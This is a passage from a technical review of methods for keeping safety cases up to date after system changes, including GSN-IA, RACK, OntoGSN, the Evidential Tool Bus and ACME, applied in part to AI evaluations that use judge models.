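- A certification authority asks for more evidence than it had previously agreed to.
- Engineers lose confidence in an item, perhaps because they learn that the person who changed it lacked the necessary competence.

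Loss of confidence applies to judge models. If a developer discovers that judge 1.0 overlooks a type of attack, every score it produced is in doubt, even though the judge is still version 1.0 and every manifest looks current. The developer can use a provenance graph to find those scores if somebody reports the discovery as an event affecting the judge. The proposal by de la Vara and colleagues outlined research but included no working tool, and it left open how changes in a chain of evidence affect the argument.

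### From system models to the safety case

*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) turns the York rules into an algorithm that starts with the system's design. Its example is a car with a power sliding door. One control unit measures the car's speed, and a second allows the door to move only at 15 km/h or less. A redundant switch independently cuts the door's power above that speed. The designers then decide to remove the switch.

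The algorithm, GSN-IA, takes the system models before and after the change, a list of what the designers added, deleted or modified, the safety case, and a set of trace links. A trace link connects an element of the safety case to the part of the system that it mentions. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It searches the system models for everything that depends on a changed part.
2. It follows trace links from all these parts to the safety case and marks the elements it reaches "recheck".
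3. It follows trace links from the deleted and modified parts alone, and changes the mark on those elements to "revise".
4. It marks the immediate neighbours of each "revise" element "recheck".
5. It carries each "recheck" mark from solutions to the goals they support, and from those goals to the goals above, until it finds nothing new.
6. It marks everything else "reuse".

"Revise" means the text may need to change because it refers to something that has changed. "Recheck" means the text can stay but the claim may no longer be true, so a goal with this label is a suspect claim.

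The two labels also spread differently. Suppose the developer rewrites G5 to allow a success rate of 7%. The change spreads upwards because the goals above may have needed 5%, and downwards because the evidence below now has to support a different statement. If only the evidence for G5 is in doubt, the doubt needs to spread only upwards, because the solutions below G5 are no worse than before.

In the sliding door's safety case, GSN-IA marked four goals that mention the redundant switch, and the four solutions that support them, as "revise". It marked four other elements as "recheck", including goal B2, which mentions the door's control unit but not the switch. The algorithm found B2 because the system model connects the control unit to the switch.

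Kokaly and colleagues report showing that the algorithm is sound, meaning that it misses no affected element. This guarantee depends on the trace links. Kokaly and colleagues marked goal B1 "reuse" because it had no link to any part of the system. But in *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems*, Kokaly (2019) words the corresponding goal as a claim that the speed unit sends accurate information to the door's control unit. B2 was flagged because it mentions that same control unit, so the algorithm would presumably have flagged B1 too if the links had been complete.

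### Six ways to raise fewer flags

A sound algorithm can still flag many elements that turn out to be fine. Kokaly and colleagues propose six techniques to reduce the unnecessary work of checking them.

| Technique | How it saves work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1: finer trace links | Links each name in a goal separately, so that only the affected names need revision | When the switch changes, the engineer revises "Redundant Switch" in B3 and leaves the rest |
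| T2: sensitivity to types of change | Ignores types of change that cannot affect a particular element | A new door state, "stuck", does not affect a goal about the state "open" |
| T3: meaning of strategies | Leaves a conclusion alone if an unaffected alternative still establishes it | With six alternative subgoals, doubt about two leaves the conclusion true |
| T4: revision without rechecking | Updates the wording without reopening the claim | The switch gets a new name |
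| T5: stronger evidence | Leaves a goal alone if its evidence has improved | Tests that showed 90% accuracy now show 100% |
| T6: integrity levels | Flags a goal's required safety level separately from its claim | Dropping a test method lowers the level that B1 can meet, but B1 may still be true |

They measured only T1. In their formula, each revised element adds 2 units of work, each name to revise within it adds another 2, and each recheck adds 1. Removing the redundant switch took 48 units without T1 and 28 with it, a reduction of 42%. The number of flagged elements stayed at twelve, because T1 only reduces the work on each revised goal. The unit values are assumptions, since nobody timed an engineer revising or rechecking.

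The other techniques can remove flags altogether, which makes mistakes more serious. T2, T4 and T5 depend on tables where an expert has listed the changes that matter to each link. If the door goal had said "not closed" instead of "open", the new state "stuck" would have affected it, and a careless entry in the table would have hidden this. T5 would be especially risky for judge models, because a developer might enter a newer judge as stronger evidence when it is no more accurate than the old one.

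After a false alarm, somebody has to read the claim and dismiss the flag. After a missed claim, people go on relying on evidence that no longer applies, and nothing prompts them to check it. This is a good reason to start with an algorithm that flags a claim whenever the change might affect it. But if every claim is flagged after every change, engineers can't tell from the flags where to look, and they may start dismissing them without reading them. Hiding a flag with a recorded reason is safer than deleting it, because a reviewer can then sample the hidden flags and count how many were real.

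### When other evidence still holds

Alternative evidence should change how far a flag travels. In a complementary argument, where a goal needs all its branches, one suspect branch is enough to make the goal suspect. In an alternative argument, where any branch would be enough, the goal loses its support only when every branch is suspect. For branches b₁ to bₙ, the two rules are:

complementary: suspect(goal) = suspect(b₁) ∨ … ∨ suspect(bₙ)

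alternative: suspect(goal) = suspect(b₁) ∧ … ∧ suspect(bₙ)

T3 applies the second rule. But software can choose between the two rules only if the kind is marked in the argument, and GSN uses the same "supported by" arrow for both kinds. Kokaly and colleagues limit T3 to a fixed set of strategies with known logic, which excludes strategies written in ordinary prose.

Suppose the developer finds mistakes in its 400 tasks and issues a new version of the task set. Sn5 becomes stale, but Sn6 does not, because the outside firm wrote its own tasks. The upper limit from Sn6 is still 3.7%, and G5 keeps its support under the second rule. If the developer instead replaces the judge, both solutions become stale because both evaluations used it, so the rule does not protect G5. Applying the rule therefore requires the closures of both solutions as well as the shape of the argument.

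Even when one branch survives, the argument is weaker, because an error in that branch alone can now mislead the developer. GSN-IA still counts G5 as true, since it treats every goal as either true or false. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that confidence can fall in this way, but they leave confidence to future work. A tool could instead give G5 a milder label, such as "reduced support", and pass it upwards, so that the people responsible for the top claim would know they were relying on a single evaluation.

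### A trial on a lane management system

Kokaly's thesis describes a working tool, MMINT-A, and a larger trial on a system that keeps a car in its lane and warns the driver when it drifts. Nine models describe the system's design, and its safety case has 100 elements, counting each safety level separately. Kokaly tried four changes.

| Change | Revise | Recheck | Cost in units | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
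| Remove the audible alarm | 4 | 10 | 18 | 82% |
| Modify the path prediction system | 0 | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| Modify how lane centring turns off | 0 | 24 | 24 | 76% |
| Modify how lane keeping turns off | 0 | 28 | 28 | 72% |

Modifying the path prediction system affected more elements of the safety case than removing the alarm, although the alarm had four direct trace links and the path prediction system had none. An engineer who looked only for elements that mention the path prediction system would have found nothing to check.

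The reductions are less informative than they look. Kokaly compared the tool with an engineer who rechecks all 100 elements by hand at one unit each, and describes this as a worst case. An engineer who knew the system would probably skip much of the argument after an alarm was removed. The trial also did not establish which flagged elements had become invalid, so it gives no rate of false positives. Kokaly created the trace links by hand and included only the obvious ones. Each missing link could lower the number of flags, which would appear in the results as a saving.

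### Checks for particular kinds of claim

GSN-IA records that a goal mentions a requirement, but not the goal's claim about it. *Checkable Safety Cases* (Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, 2020) proposed adding this information. It defines types of GSN element for claims that recur in many safety cases. For example, a "requirement satisfaction" goal is always a claim that the system meets one requirement, and it links directly to that requirement in the engineering model. Because the type identifies the kind of claim, software can apply a check designed for that kind.

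They illustrate the checks with a system that drives a car through intersections:

- The designers delete a requirement to detect potholes and small objects. The goal about that requirement now has a broken link.
- They add a requirement for short-range cameras. No goal covers it yet, so the argument is incomplete.
- They change "medium range zone" to "long range zone" in a sensor requirement. The existing verification results are out of date, because the new zone needs different sensors.

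The check for new requirements detects when a safety case needs a new goal. GSN-IA cannot do this, though it can find existing elements affected by an addition. The same check would be useful for AI evaluations. If a developer adds a category to its list of dangerous capabilities, all the old scores remain current, but the argument no longer covers the whole list.

Cârlan and colleagues state that their checks identify only elements that a change has actually affected. This claim seems too strong for the check on verification results, which marks results as out of date after any modification to the requirement's text or to the component, even a corrected spelling mistake. They plan to investigate which changes do not require new verification. They also suggest using MMINT-A for any change that their checks do not cover, which would bring back its false alarms in those cases.

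The team built a tool, FASTEN.Safe, and automated several of the checks, including one that regenerates verification results. Its main practical drawback is that it needs a model of every document behind the safety case. Cârlan and colleagues note that companies often keep these documents as plain text, especially for older systems, and spread them across separate tools. This would be easier for AI evaluations because their logs are already structured data, but the claims in an AI safety case would still need types and links.

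### What engineers were using in 2021

A year later, *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviewed the methods published between 2000 and 2020. The review found 65 papers describing 26 approaches, two of which were in commercial tools. Engineers in industry still did this work by hand.

Of the 26 approaches, 15 found only the elements that a change affects directly and did not trace its indirect effects through the argument. Three avoided the problem by regenerating the safety case. The other eight, including MMINT-A and Kelly and McDermid's own tool, traced the indirect effects. The review rated 17 approaches as prone to false alarms. The remaining nine were the three that regenerate the safety case and six others, including Checkable Safety Cases, which two of the reviewers had helped to create. Only two approaches measured the size of an impact, and none handled a change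 in the assumptions about where and how people would use the system.

Kokaly and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, which suggested that engineers spend 50 to 100 hours a year on change impact analysis, or about 3% to 6% of an 1,800-hour working year. Updating the safety case is only part of that manual work. The engineers found it harder to trace the effects of a change on requirements, specifications and test cases than on source code. Information overload was the second most common difficulty they mentioned, so a tool that produces long lists of doubtful flags could make matters worse.

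### Changes in operating conditions for learned components

Machine learning makes it harder to trace a change from the system to the argument. In conventional software, an engineer can link a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A learned component has no such lines, so *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) proposes explicit links between requirements, data, models and test results. Even with these links, engineers can't reliably judge a change's effect from its size. According to *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, it may be impossible to predict how a small change in the training data will affect the model, so current practice would require a full assessment and a new safety case after retraining.

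In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) address part of the gap the review found. Their method traces a change in the input space, the range of situations a component must handle, to datasets and performance requirements, and from there to arguments that the developers used enough suitable data. The analysis is partly quantitative and ends with recommendations for the safety engineer. They built the method into the FASTEN environment and demonstrated it on a component that detects pedestrians for an automated car.

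Suppose the manufacturer of such a car decides to allow driving at night. The model, images and test results are unchanged, so comparing file versions reveals no difference. But a dataset with few pedestrians in the dark no longer supports the claim that the data are sufficient, and an average detection rate from daytime tests may not meet the requirement at night. Detecting this problem requires a link from the context, "daytime driving", to the dataset chosen to match it. For a language model, the equivalent might be a launch in a new language or access to a tool that the evaluation never included.

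*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes a way to determine which potential damage is actual damage. It attaches semantic tags to the argument and expresses each item of evidence as a metric or a logical formula, so that a query can highlight the evidence a change has made invalid. The paper's example is a camera-based emergency braking system, but the method also suits G5, because its context C5 already requires the upper confidence limit to be below 5%. A program can only mark G5 as suspect until the regrade is done. It can then compare the new upper limit of 6.7% with 5% and report that the evidence no longer supports the claim.

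## Storing evidence and arguments as one searchable graph

Manifests and trace links attach to individual elements of a safety case, while the evidence stays in the tools that produced it. Engineers can instead copy the records from all those tools into one graph database and search it. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, funded a large attempt at this through Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), a programme that aims to help certifiers judge quickly whether a system's risk is acceptable. Three teams generated evidence about software, and three others assembled evidence into assurance cases. GE and Galois built the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK), the database between the two groups. It is open source, and Vanderbilt ISIS's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal* lists it among the programme's tools.

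### How RACK organises evidence

RACK stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Test 12, verifies, Requirement 7". Its ontology, a formal vocabulary, defines the types of thing the database may contain and the relations allowed between them. The ontology starts from the three basic types in PROV and adds the types that certification needs.

| PROV type | Examples of kinds in RACK |
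|---|---|
| Entity | Requirement, system, hazard, test, test result, file |
| Activity | Hazard identification, code development, test execution |
| Agent | Person, tool |

Each kind can have narrower kinds under it, and a query for the broad kind also finds the narrow ones by default. A team can therefore add "software requirement" under "requirement" without breaking anyone else's queries.

Evidence arrives from many tools in many formats, and RACK brings it into the common form in stages:

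1. A script extracts the relevant facts from a tool's output and writes them to a table with one row per item.
2. A template generated from the ontology maps each column to an attribute or a link.
3. RACK checks the format of dates and numbers and looks up each item by its identifier. It creates the item if it is new, but rejects links to items that do not exist.
4. After loading everything, it counts links and attributes to find violations of the ontology, such as a requirement without a description.
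5. Ready-made queries look for gaps that matter to certifiers, such as requirements with no passing test.

The third stage prevents anyone from loading a test for a requirement that isn't in the database. The fourth and fifth find links that should exist but don't. If the ontology treats a link as optional, the count in the fourth stage can't reveal that it's missing, so finding it requires a fifth-stage query written for that kind of link. Size was less of a problem, as RACK loaded a package of 2.5 million triples in under 15 minutes, including the checks on types and links.

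To find out what a test result says about the system, a query follows this path:

test result → test → software requirement → higher-level requirement → system component

Projects differ in how many layers of requirements they have. SPARQL, the query language RACK uses, lets a query follow the same type of link any number of times, so one short query works for every project. Following the same path in reverse, from a component or requirement, gives all the passed, failed and indeterminate tests beneath it. The path to the code instead goes through the activity that produced the result, if someone recorded which version of the code that activity used.

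### DesCert's evidence for a drone

DesCert, a team from SRI International, Honeywell Research and the University of Washington, was one of the three teams that generated evidence. Shankar and colleagues describe its case study, a fail-safe module for ArduCopter, open-source software for flying drones. When the module detects a low battery, loss of GPS or ground communication, or flight outside the permitted area, it makes the drone hover, return to its launch point or land.

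DesCert supplied RACK with records of several kinds of artifact:

- requirements written in CLEAR, a restricted form of English that software can analyse;
- the results of checking those requirements for contradictions and gaps;
- tests generated from the requirements, with the expected outcomes;
- formal models generated from the requirements, and the results of running a model checker called Sally on them;
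- the software architecture and evidence about its general properties.

The artifacts stayed in ordinary files outside the database. RACK received their metadata, such as labels, tool settings and file locations, connected by seven relations from PROV. Four of these are *used*, *wasGeneratedBy*, *wasDerivedFrom* and *wasAssociatedWith*. Of the other three, *wasAttributedTo* links an artifact to the person or tool responsible for it, *actedOnBehalfOf* links one agent to another, and *wasInformedBy* links an activity to an earlier one it drew on.

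For example, Sally checked the claim that the module leaves its normal state when the battery falls below a threshold. In the graph, these relations link the result back to the checking activity, then to the formal model it used, and then to the set of requirements the model came from. While writing the requirements, the team had noticed that a drone with a low battery needs GPS to return to its launch point, so they added a requirement to land immediately if GPS is also lost. Any check made before that addition would be stale evidence, and a search along these links would find it.

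To connect evidence to certification, DesCert added another kind of node, the property. A property is a statement that an artifact must satisfy, and it plays much the same role as a low-level goal in GSN. Some properties are generic, for example that no two requirements contradict each other, and others are specific to the application, like the one about the battery. Each property links to the artifact it is about. It can also link to a hazard it mitigates and to one of the about 71 objectives in DO-178C, the guidance for certifying airborne software. If a requirement changes, a query can therefore list the affected analysis results, the properties they were meant to establish, and the certification objectives that may have lost support.

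DesCert also wrote plugins that record evidence whenever a developer builds the software. In a small demonstration project, one plugin ran Randoop, a test generator, and recorded the commit, the settings and the number of tests generated (885). Another plugin then converted the record and loaded it into RACK. The settings included a 30-second time limit, which can cause Randoop to generate different tests on different runs, according to a comment in the configuration file. A reviewer with a complete record of the inputs therefore might not be able to reproduce the same 885 tests, but could still see which version of the code they were for.

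Shankar and colleagues call this first phase largely exploratory. They tracked several of the objectives for the two less critical of DO-178C's four main levels, and did not collect evidence about the source code systematically. They also made no serious attempt at tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool's output can be trusted. Every model-checking result depends on the program that translates CLEAR requirements into Sally models, but nobody had yet certified that this program preserves the requirements' meaning. If someone found a fault in the translator, a query of the graph could find the affected results, but only if it followed links to agents as well as to inputs.

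### Putting the argument in the same graph

RACK holds evidence, but the ARCOS teams that built assurance cases kept their arguments in their own tools. One tool, ARBITER, collects data from RACK and proposes an assurance case for a person to review. Another, AACE, fills in standard patterns for security arguments with data from an evidence manager that draws on RACK. A query that starts in RACK can therefore reach a certification objective, but reaching the claims in an argument requires one of these tools.

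Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) express GSN as an ontology in *OntoGSN*. They went through the GSN standard sentence by sentence three times and translated it into 468 assertions and 58 rules. Goals, strategies and solutions become nodes, connected by the links *supportedBy* and *inContextOf*. The ontology also has a link that GSN diagrams lack, *refersTo*, which runs from a solution or a context to an artifact.

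The rules let software draw conclusions from the argument. For instance, if an assumption is not valid, a rule marks every element that relies on it as not valid. The reverse does not hold, because one valid assumption does not make a goal valid. "Not valid" would be too strong a label for stale evidence, because the claim it supports may still be true. OntoGSN's *inDoubt* flag, taken from the part of GSN that deals with challenges to an argument, is closer to the meaning of a suspect claim.

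The demonstration concerns whether a large language model can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues wrote 15 questions that engineers, domain experts and auditors might ask about such a case, and turned them into queries. Four of them give an idea of the range:

- Which goals or strategies does the defeater "Jailbreak" affect? (A defeater is a goal or solution that challenges part of the argument.)
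- Which solutions do not refer to any artifact?
- Which goals have a context that refers to the "GPT" model?
- Which solutions are more than 180 days old?

The query for the first question finds defeaters whose text contains "jailbreak" and follows their links to whatever they challenge, so it would miss a defeater worded "prompt that bypasses the safeguards". The query about GPT follows a link to an artifact, which is more reliable if everyone links to the same node for the same model.

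As described, the age query compares a solution's *published* field with a cutoff date. But in Bueno Momčilović's online reference *OntoGSN* (2025), *published* is a true-or-false field that belongs to whole arguments, so the query would need another field. Age is also a poor sign of staleness, because a result becomes stale when one of its inputs changes, such as when the developer replaces the model, and that can happen within a day or not for a year.

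The evaluation covered the ontology's quality more than its usefulness. An automatic scanner found common design mistakes, most of which the team fixed. A reasoning program loaded an example case and found no contradictions. Specialists in safety arguments and in ontologies also gave comments. None of this measured whether engineers using OntoGSN find affected claims faster or miss fewer of them. In a message to the GSN community, Bueno Momcilovic described the software around the ontology as a workbench for experiments that complements existing tools.

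When a safety case has to keep up with a changing system, the research institute behind OntoGSN, fortiss, recommends building a second ontology, a "world model" of the system and its surroundings. The user links the model's elements to claims, writes queries that connect those elements to live data, and schedules a job to run the queries and rules. Most of the effort would probably go into the world model, which each user has to build for their own system.

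### A query from a judge to the goals

OntoGSN's *refersTo* link ends at an artifact, and the ontology has no relations for recording where that artifact came from. PROV has those relations but doesn't represent goals. Both use triples, so a developer can load them into one database and declare every OntoGSN artifact to be a PROV entity too. The query below, written in plain words instead of SPARQL syntax, then finds every goal supported by results from version 1.0 of a judge model.

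```
FIND every goal G where
    G  supportedBy (one or more steps)      solution S
    S  refersTo                             artifact R
    R  wasDerivedFrom (zero or more steps)  artifact T
    T  wasGeneratedBy                       activity A
    A  used OR wasAssociatedWith            judge J
    J  has name "Judge" and version "1.0"
RETURN G, S, T
```

In the earlier constructed example, S is the solution Sn5, R is the summary it cites, T is the set of scores, and A is the grading run. The query returns G5 with Sn5, and also G5 with Sn6 because the outside firm used the same judge. It also returns T, so the developer can see which scores to regrade.

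Because the query allows "one or more steps", it follows *supportedBy* links all the way up and also returns every goal above G5. If it allowed only one step, it would return only the goals directly above the solutions. A developer might use the one-step version to plan the regrading and the multi-step version to see who needs to know about it. Neither version accounts for alternative evidence, so a goal is still listed even if it has a second, unaffected branch.

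The fifth condition accepts two relations because teams may record a judge either as an input to the grading or as an agent responsible for it. The query needs a further condition that follows *inContextOf*. Otherwise, if a context refers to scores from the old judge, perhaps because the developer used them to choose a threshold, the query will miss the goals that rely on that context.

The query specifies a version, so it also works when the judge hasn't changed but the developer has lost confidence in it. A search for all the stale evidence in a safety case would also need the current version of every input.

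An empty answer may mean either that no goal depends on judge 1.0 or that somebody forgot one of the links. The developer can check for some of these omissions with OntoGSN's query for solutions that refer to no artifact, and with a similar query for grading runs that have no judge.

### Generating the diagram from the graph

With OntoGSN, people write the argument first and then store it in the graph. In *Weaving the Web of Assurance*, Karpati, Gao and Carte (2026) instead treat the graph as the original, and software draws GSN diagrams from it on request. They presented the method, Aspect-Oriented Property Graphs (AOPG), in July 2026 at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment. The method came out of work on digital control systems in the nuclear industry.

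In a property graph, nodes and links can have attributes. An evidence node in AOPG has attributes for its type, location, date, provenance and "validity window", the period during which people may rely on it. Other nodes represent hazards and their causes, required properties of the system, obligations on its components, the mechanisms that meet those obligations, and the activities that verify them.

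Karpati and colleagues propose several kinds of query over this graph. Coverage queries find gaps, such as a hazard that no required property addresses. Freshness queries find expired tests and obligations supported only by stale evidence. Change-impact queries start from a modified element, such as a component or an operating condition, and follow the links to everything downstream that people should reconsider. A reviewer then decides whether the evidence is still adequate.

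The validity window works well when evidence loses relevance gradually, for example when a component wears out and needs testing every two years. It is less suited to AI evaluations. If an evaluation has a 90-day window and the developer replaces the judge on the second day, the freshness query will report the result as current for another 88 days. The change-impact query might not help either, because AOPG's published node types include none for the tools or datasets behind a test. AOPG stores provenance as an attribute of the evidence node, so a query can read it but can't follow it to another node. A developer could add node types for judges and task sets, and the same queries would then reach them.

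To draw a GSN diagram, software follows fixed rules:

1. It chooses a required property or a hazard as the starting point and writes the top goal from it.
2. It turns each more detailed property into a subgoal.
3. Below these it adds goals for the obligations on components and for the mechanisms that meet them.
4. It adds a goal stating that each verification activity took place and was adequate, with the resulting evidence as a solution.
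5. It attaches operating conditions and assumptions as contexts.

Engineers then have no second copy of the argument to update, because they regenerate the diagram when the graph changes. The fourth step also makes explicit the claim that the test itself was good enough, which usually stays implicit in GSN. For G5, this would be the natural place to argue that the judge is accurate.

The disadvantage is that the rules can't add reasoning that the graph lacks. GSN strategies explain why the subgoals are enough to establish the goal, and AOPG may reduce them to labels such as "Argue by refinement". A complete graph can therefore produce a tidy diagram of a weak argument. Karpati and colleagues also warn that people who see only the diagram may miss links that don't fit into a tree, such as several branches depending on one component.

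Karpati and colleagues describe their method as conceptual and experimental. They plan to have a language model extract safety information from public licensing applications into Neo4j, a graph database, and then test whether queries help reviewers find problems faster or more reliably than reading alone. The test would measure a benefit that the evaluation of OntoGSN did not settle, although extraction errors could distort the graph.

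### The cost of a shared vocabulary

SACM leaves teams to name many relations themselves. With a shared ontology, they use the same names, so the same query works on evidence from every supplier. In ARCOS, at least six other teams connected their tools to RACK. A common vocabulary for AI evaluations would let a developer search its own results and an outside firm's together, which is how the query above found that Sn5 and Sn6 share a judge.

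Somebody has to maintain that agreement. RACK's ontology runs to about 7,800 lines, and a representative from each ARCOS team met every two weeks to decide on changes. When the ontology changed, old data and queries could stop fitting it, so GE and Galois packaged each dataset with the version of the ontology it was written for, which let users restore an earlier state. OntoGSN has to follow the GSN standard, which others control, and a new edition would require going through the text again.

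Engineers on the programme also needed more help loading data into RACK than its developers had expected. Most were not ontology specialists, and some struggled even to install RACK. The developers report that a web page that loads a prepared package with one click was the turning point. Preparing the package still takes work, since the programme's target system needed about 170 data files. An AI developer would have an advantage because frameworks such as Inspect already produce structured logs, but somebody would have to map Inspect's "grader" to the ontology's "judge" and update the mapping when the log format changes.

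Even with a shared vocabulary, people may give the same thing different names. RACK includes a tool that suggests possible duplicate records, such as two whose identifiers differ only by a hyphen, and a person decides whether to merge them. The tool then builds a merged copy of the graph and leaves the original untouched. It gives a low score to pairs such as "SRS_Req1" and "SRS_Req2" from the same document, because names that differ by one digit often belong to different things. Judge models need the same care, because merging "judge-1.0" with "judge-1.1" could make the query for version 1.0 flag goals that never depended on it, while leaving "judge-1.0" and "Judge 1.0" separate could make the query miss goals that did.

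## Running the evidence checks again automatically

A query over a provenance graph can show a developer which results are stale, but somebody still has to repeat the tests. Programmers automated a similar job decades ago with build systems such as make. Several teams have tried to do the same for safety evidence, so that a change reruns the affected tools and the new results go into the safety case.

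The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) automatically reruns a wide range of analysis and testing tools and stores the claims their results support, together with the evidence. John Rushby conceived the idea. According to *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024), the first implementation has not changed since 2016, but Beyene and Ruess later extended the work and connected it to Jenkins, a program that runs jobs automatically when developers change their code. The current version, ETB2, is a joint project of SRI and fortiss.

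Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) applied the Evidential Tool Bus to automated valet parking in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*. The team, from fortiss and the car-parts maker DENSO, describes its experience as preliminary. The driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone, and the car plans a path to a free space and follows it. A learned object detector looks for obstacles and triggers the emergency brake. The main safety requirement is that the car must never hit a pedestrian while it is moving.

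### From a GSN pattern to Datalog rules

The team drew the argument in a notation close to GSN, then translated it into Datalog, a logic programming language. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right. The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". The version below shortens the names and leaves out some inputs and all output reports.

```
g1(System, Reqs, ODD) :-
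    parts(System, Parts),
    g2(Reqs, Specs),
    g3(Parts, Specs, ODD),
    g4(System, Specs, ODD).

g2(Reqs, Specs) :-
    g6(Reqs),
    g7(Reqs, Specs).
```

The top goal, G1, is that the parking system is safe. It holds if the requirements are sound (G2), each component is safe (G3) and the system as a whole is safe (G4). G2 holds if somebody has validated the requirements (G6) and translated them into formal specifications (G7). Similar rules break G3 down into the object detector (G8), the path planner (G9) and the controls (G10), and G4 into scenario testing (G11), cybersecurity monitoring (G12) and run-time monitoring (G13).

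The variable Specs is an output of G7 and an input to G3 and G4, so the rules record a dependency between branches that GSN has no link for. But the team translated only goals, strategies and "supported by" links into Datalog, so contexts and assumptions appear in the rules only if somebody turns them into inputs.

ETB works through the rules from top to bottom and left to right. If every condition holds, it returns the list of established claims, which is the assurance case. Otherwise it returns the step that failed.

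### A wrapper around a testing tool

The lowest conditions in the rules are calls to tools. Each tool needs a wrapper, a small program that gives the tool its inputs and returns its outputs to ETB. The wrapper has a "mode" that marks each argument as an input (+) or an output (−). For G11, the team used OpenSBT, which searches simulated traffic for situations that the car handles badly. Its mode is (+,+,+,−,−):

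| Argument | Mode | Content |
|---|---|---|
| System | + | The path to the system under test |
| Specs | + | The formal specifications |
| ODD | + | The operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car may drive itself |
| Scenarios | − | The test inputs that failed |
| Critical tests | − | Records of how the vehicles and people moved in those tests |

The three inputs work like an input manifest, except that the developer must declare them before the tool runs. ETB then stores the outputs under a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's content. If the content changes, so does the digest. fortiss' *Evidential Toolbus 2* describes the evidence store as tamper-resistant.

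The first input is a path, not a file. If an engineer retrains the object detector and saves it to the same path, ETB may not detect that the system has changed.

The published wrapper also reads the specifications file twice and never reads the ODD file. This may be only a slip in the printed code, but the team expects the ODD to change. They describe a second tool that could update it from the car's behaviour in operation, which would cause OpenSBT to run again. With this wrapper, OpenSBT would run at the right time but without the new conditions, and ETB would store the result as fresh evidence.

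The wrapper also adds the claim to ETB's database as soon as OpenSBT finishes, without checking the result. In the published run, OpenSBT found critical tests, and ETB stored them as the evidence for G11. The claim therefore shows only that the testing took place, although the rule for G4 uses it to conclude that the system is safe. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove individual claims valid, for example that no further failing tests exist.

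Datalog can express the missing check. Shankar's *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus* includes an example that uses Yices, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The example's rule has two conditions, that Yices ran on the formula and that it returned "sat", meaning it found such values. A second condition on G11 could likewise require that the list of failing scenarios is empty or that a person has reviewed each one.

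### What runs again after a requirement changes

Suppose an engineer edits the requirements. ETB searches the rules for the goals that the edit could affect and divides them into two groups.

| Goals | Why the change affects them | When they run again |
|---|---|---|
| G1, G2, G6, G7 | They take the requirements as an input | Always |
| G3, G4, G8, G9, G10 | They take the specifications, which G7 produces from the requirements | Only if a re-run goal has produced a different artifact |

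If the engineer has only reworded a sentence, G7 may produce the same specifications as before, in which case ETB can keep the old results for the detector, the planner and the controls. If the engineer has extended the requirement from pedestrians to cyclists, the specifications will differ, and ETB has to check the components again. By the printed rules, G11, G12 and G13 would also need checking again in that case, since all three take the specifications as input, but Sorokin and colleagues do not list them.

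In build systems, stopping a rebuild when a recomputed result hasn't changed is called "early cutoff". *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment to a source file. The build system recompiles the file, but because the output is the same as before, it doesn't rebuild the program that uses it. The newer build systems Shake and Bazel can do this, but Make can't because it relies on modification times, and a recompiled file gets a new one even if its content is identical. Version numbers in a manifest cause the same problem if every re-run increases them, even when the results are unchanged.

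Early cutoff can save a great deal of work, but it has two conditions. First, the tool must produce identical output when nothing relevant has changed. A report that includes today's date doesn't meet this condition, because its digest will differ from one day to the next even if the results are the same. Second, the re-run must use the new input. If a wrapper passes the tool an old file, the output will be the same as before, and the system will stop there as if the change had been harmless.

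Sorokin and colleagues do not report how much time or work ETB saved. They show it integrated with only one tool, OpenSBT. They wrote the Datalog rules by hand, which they expect to become difficult for a full assurance case, and were working on a way to generate them from GSN. In the same year, *Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated ETB2 on an industrial aviation workflow, using DesCert to generate the evidence and RACK to organise it.

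### Model queries and proofs attached to solutions

With ETB, a program that runs tools produces the argument. *ACCESS* keeps the argument as a diagram that engineers can edit and attaches an executable check to the evidence. Its tool, the Assurance Case Management Environment (ACME), stores the safety case in SACM. A GSN solution cites an SACM artifact, which records the type and location of a file, such as a spreadsheet, design model or mathematical proof. For spreadsheets and models, the artifact can also hold a short query that returns true or false.

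The main example is an underwater vehicle that does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. A component called the Last Response Engine slows the vehicle down or steers it away when it gets too close to an obstacle. One goal in the safety case is that this component is free from deadlock, a state in which the software is stuck and can't continue. The solution Sn3 supports the goal with a proof in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. ACME tests this evidence as follows:

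1. The engineer selects "evaluate" on the diagram.
2. ACME follows the citation from Sn3 to the artifact, which points to an Isabelle file.
3. It sends the file to an Isabelle server.
4. Isabelle tries to check the proof and returns any errors.
5. ACME puts an error marker on Sn3.

The team deliberately introduced an error to show the marker. In practice, an engineer might see the marker after editing the model of the component's behaviour. The proof could fail even if the component cannot deadlock, because the automatic proof steps may no longer fit the edited model. The goal would be suspect until somebody repaired the proof or found a real deadlock. A successful proof covers only the model, not the software. The safety case has a separate goal that the software matches the model, which the team left undeveloped.

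Another check recalculates a number from a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet lists the parts of a sensor's power supply, how often each part fails, and how many of those failures could be dangerous because no safety mechanism catches them. The query computes

metric = 1 − (rate of uncaught dangerous failures) / (total failure rate of safety-related parts)

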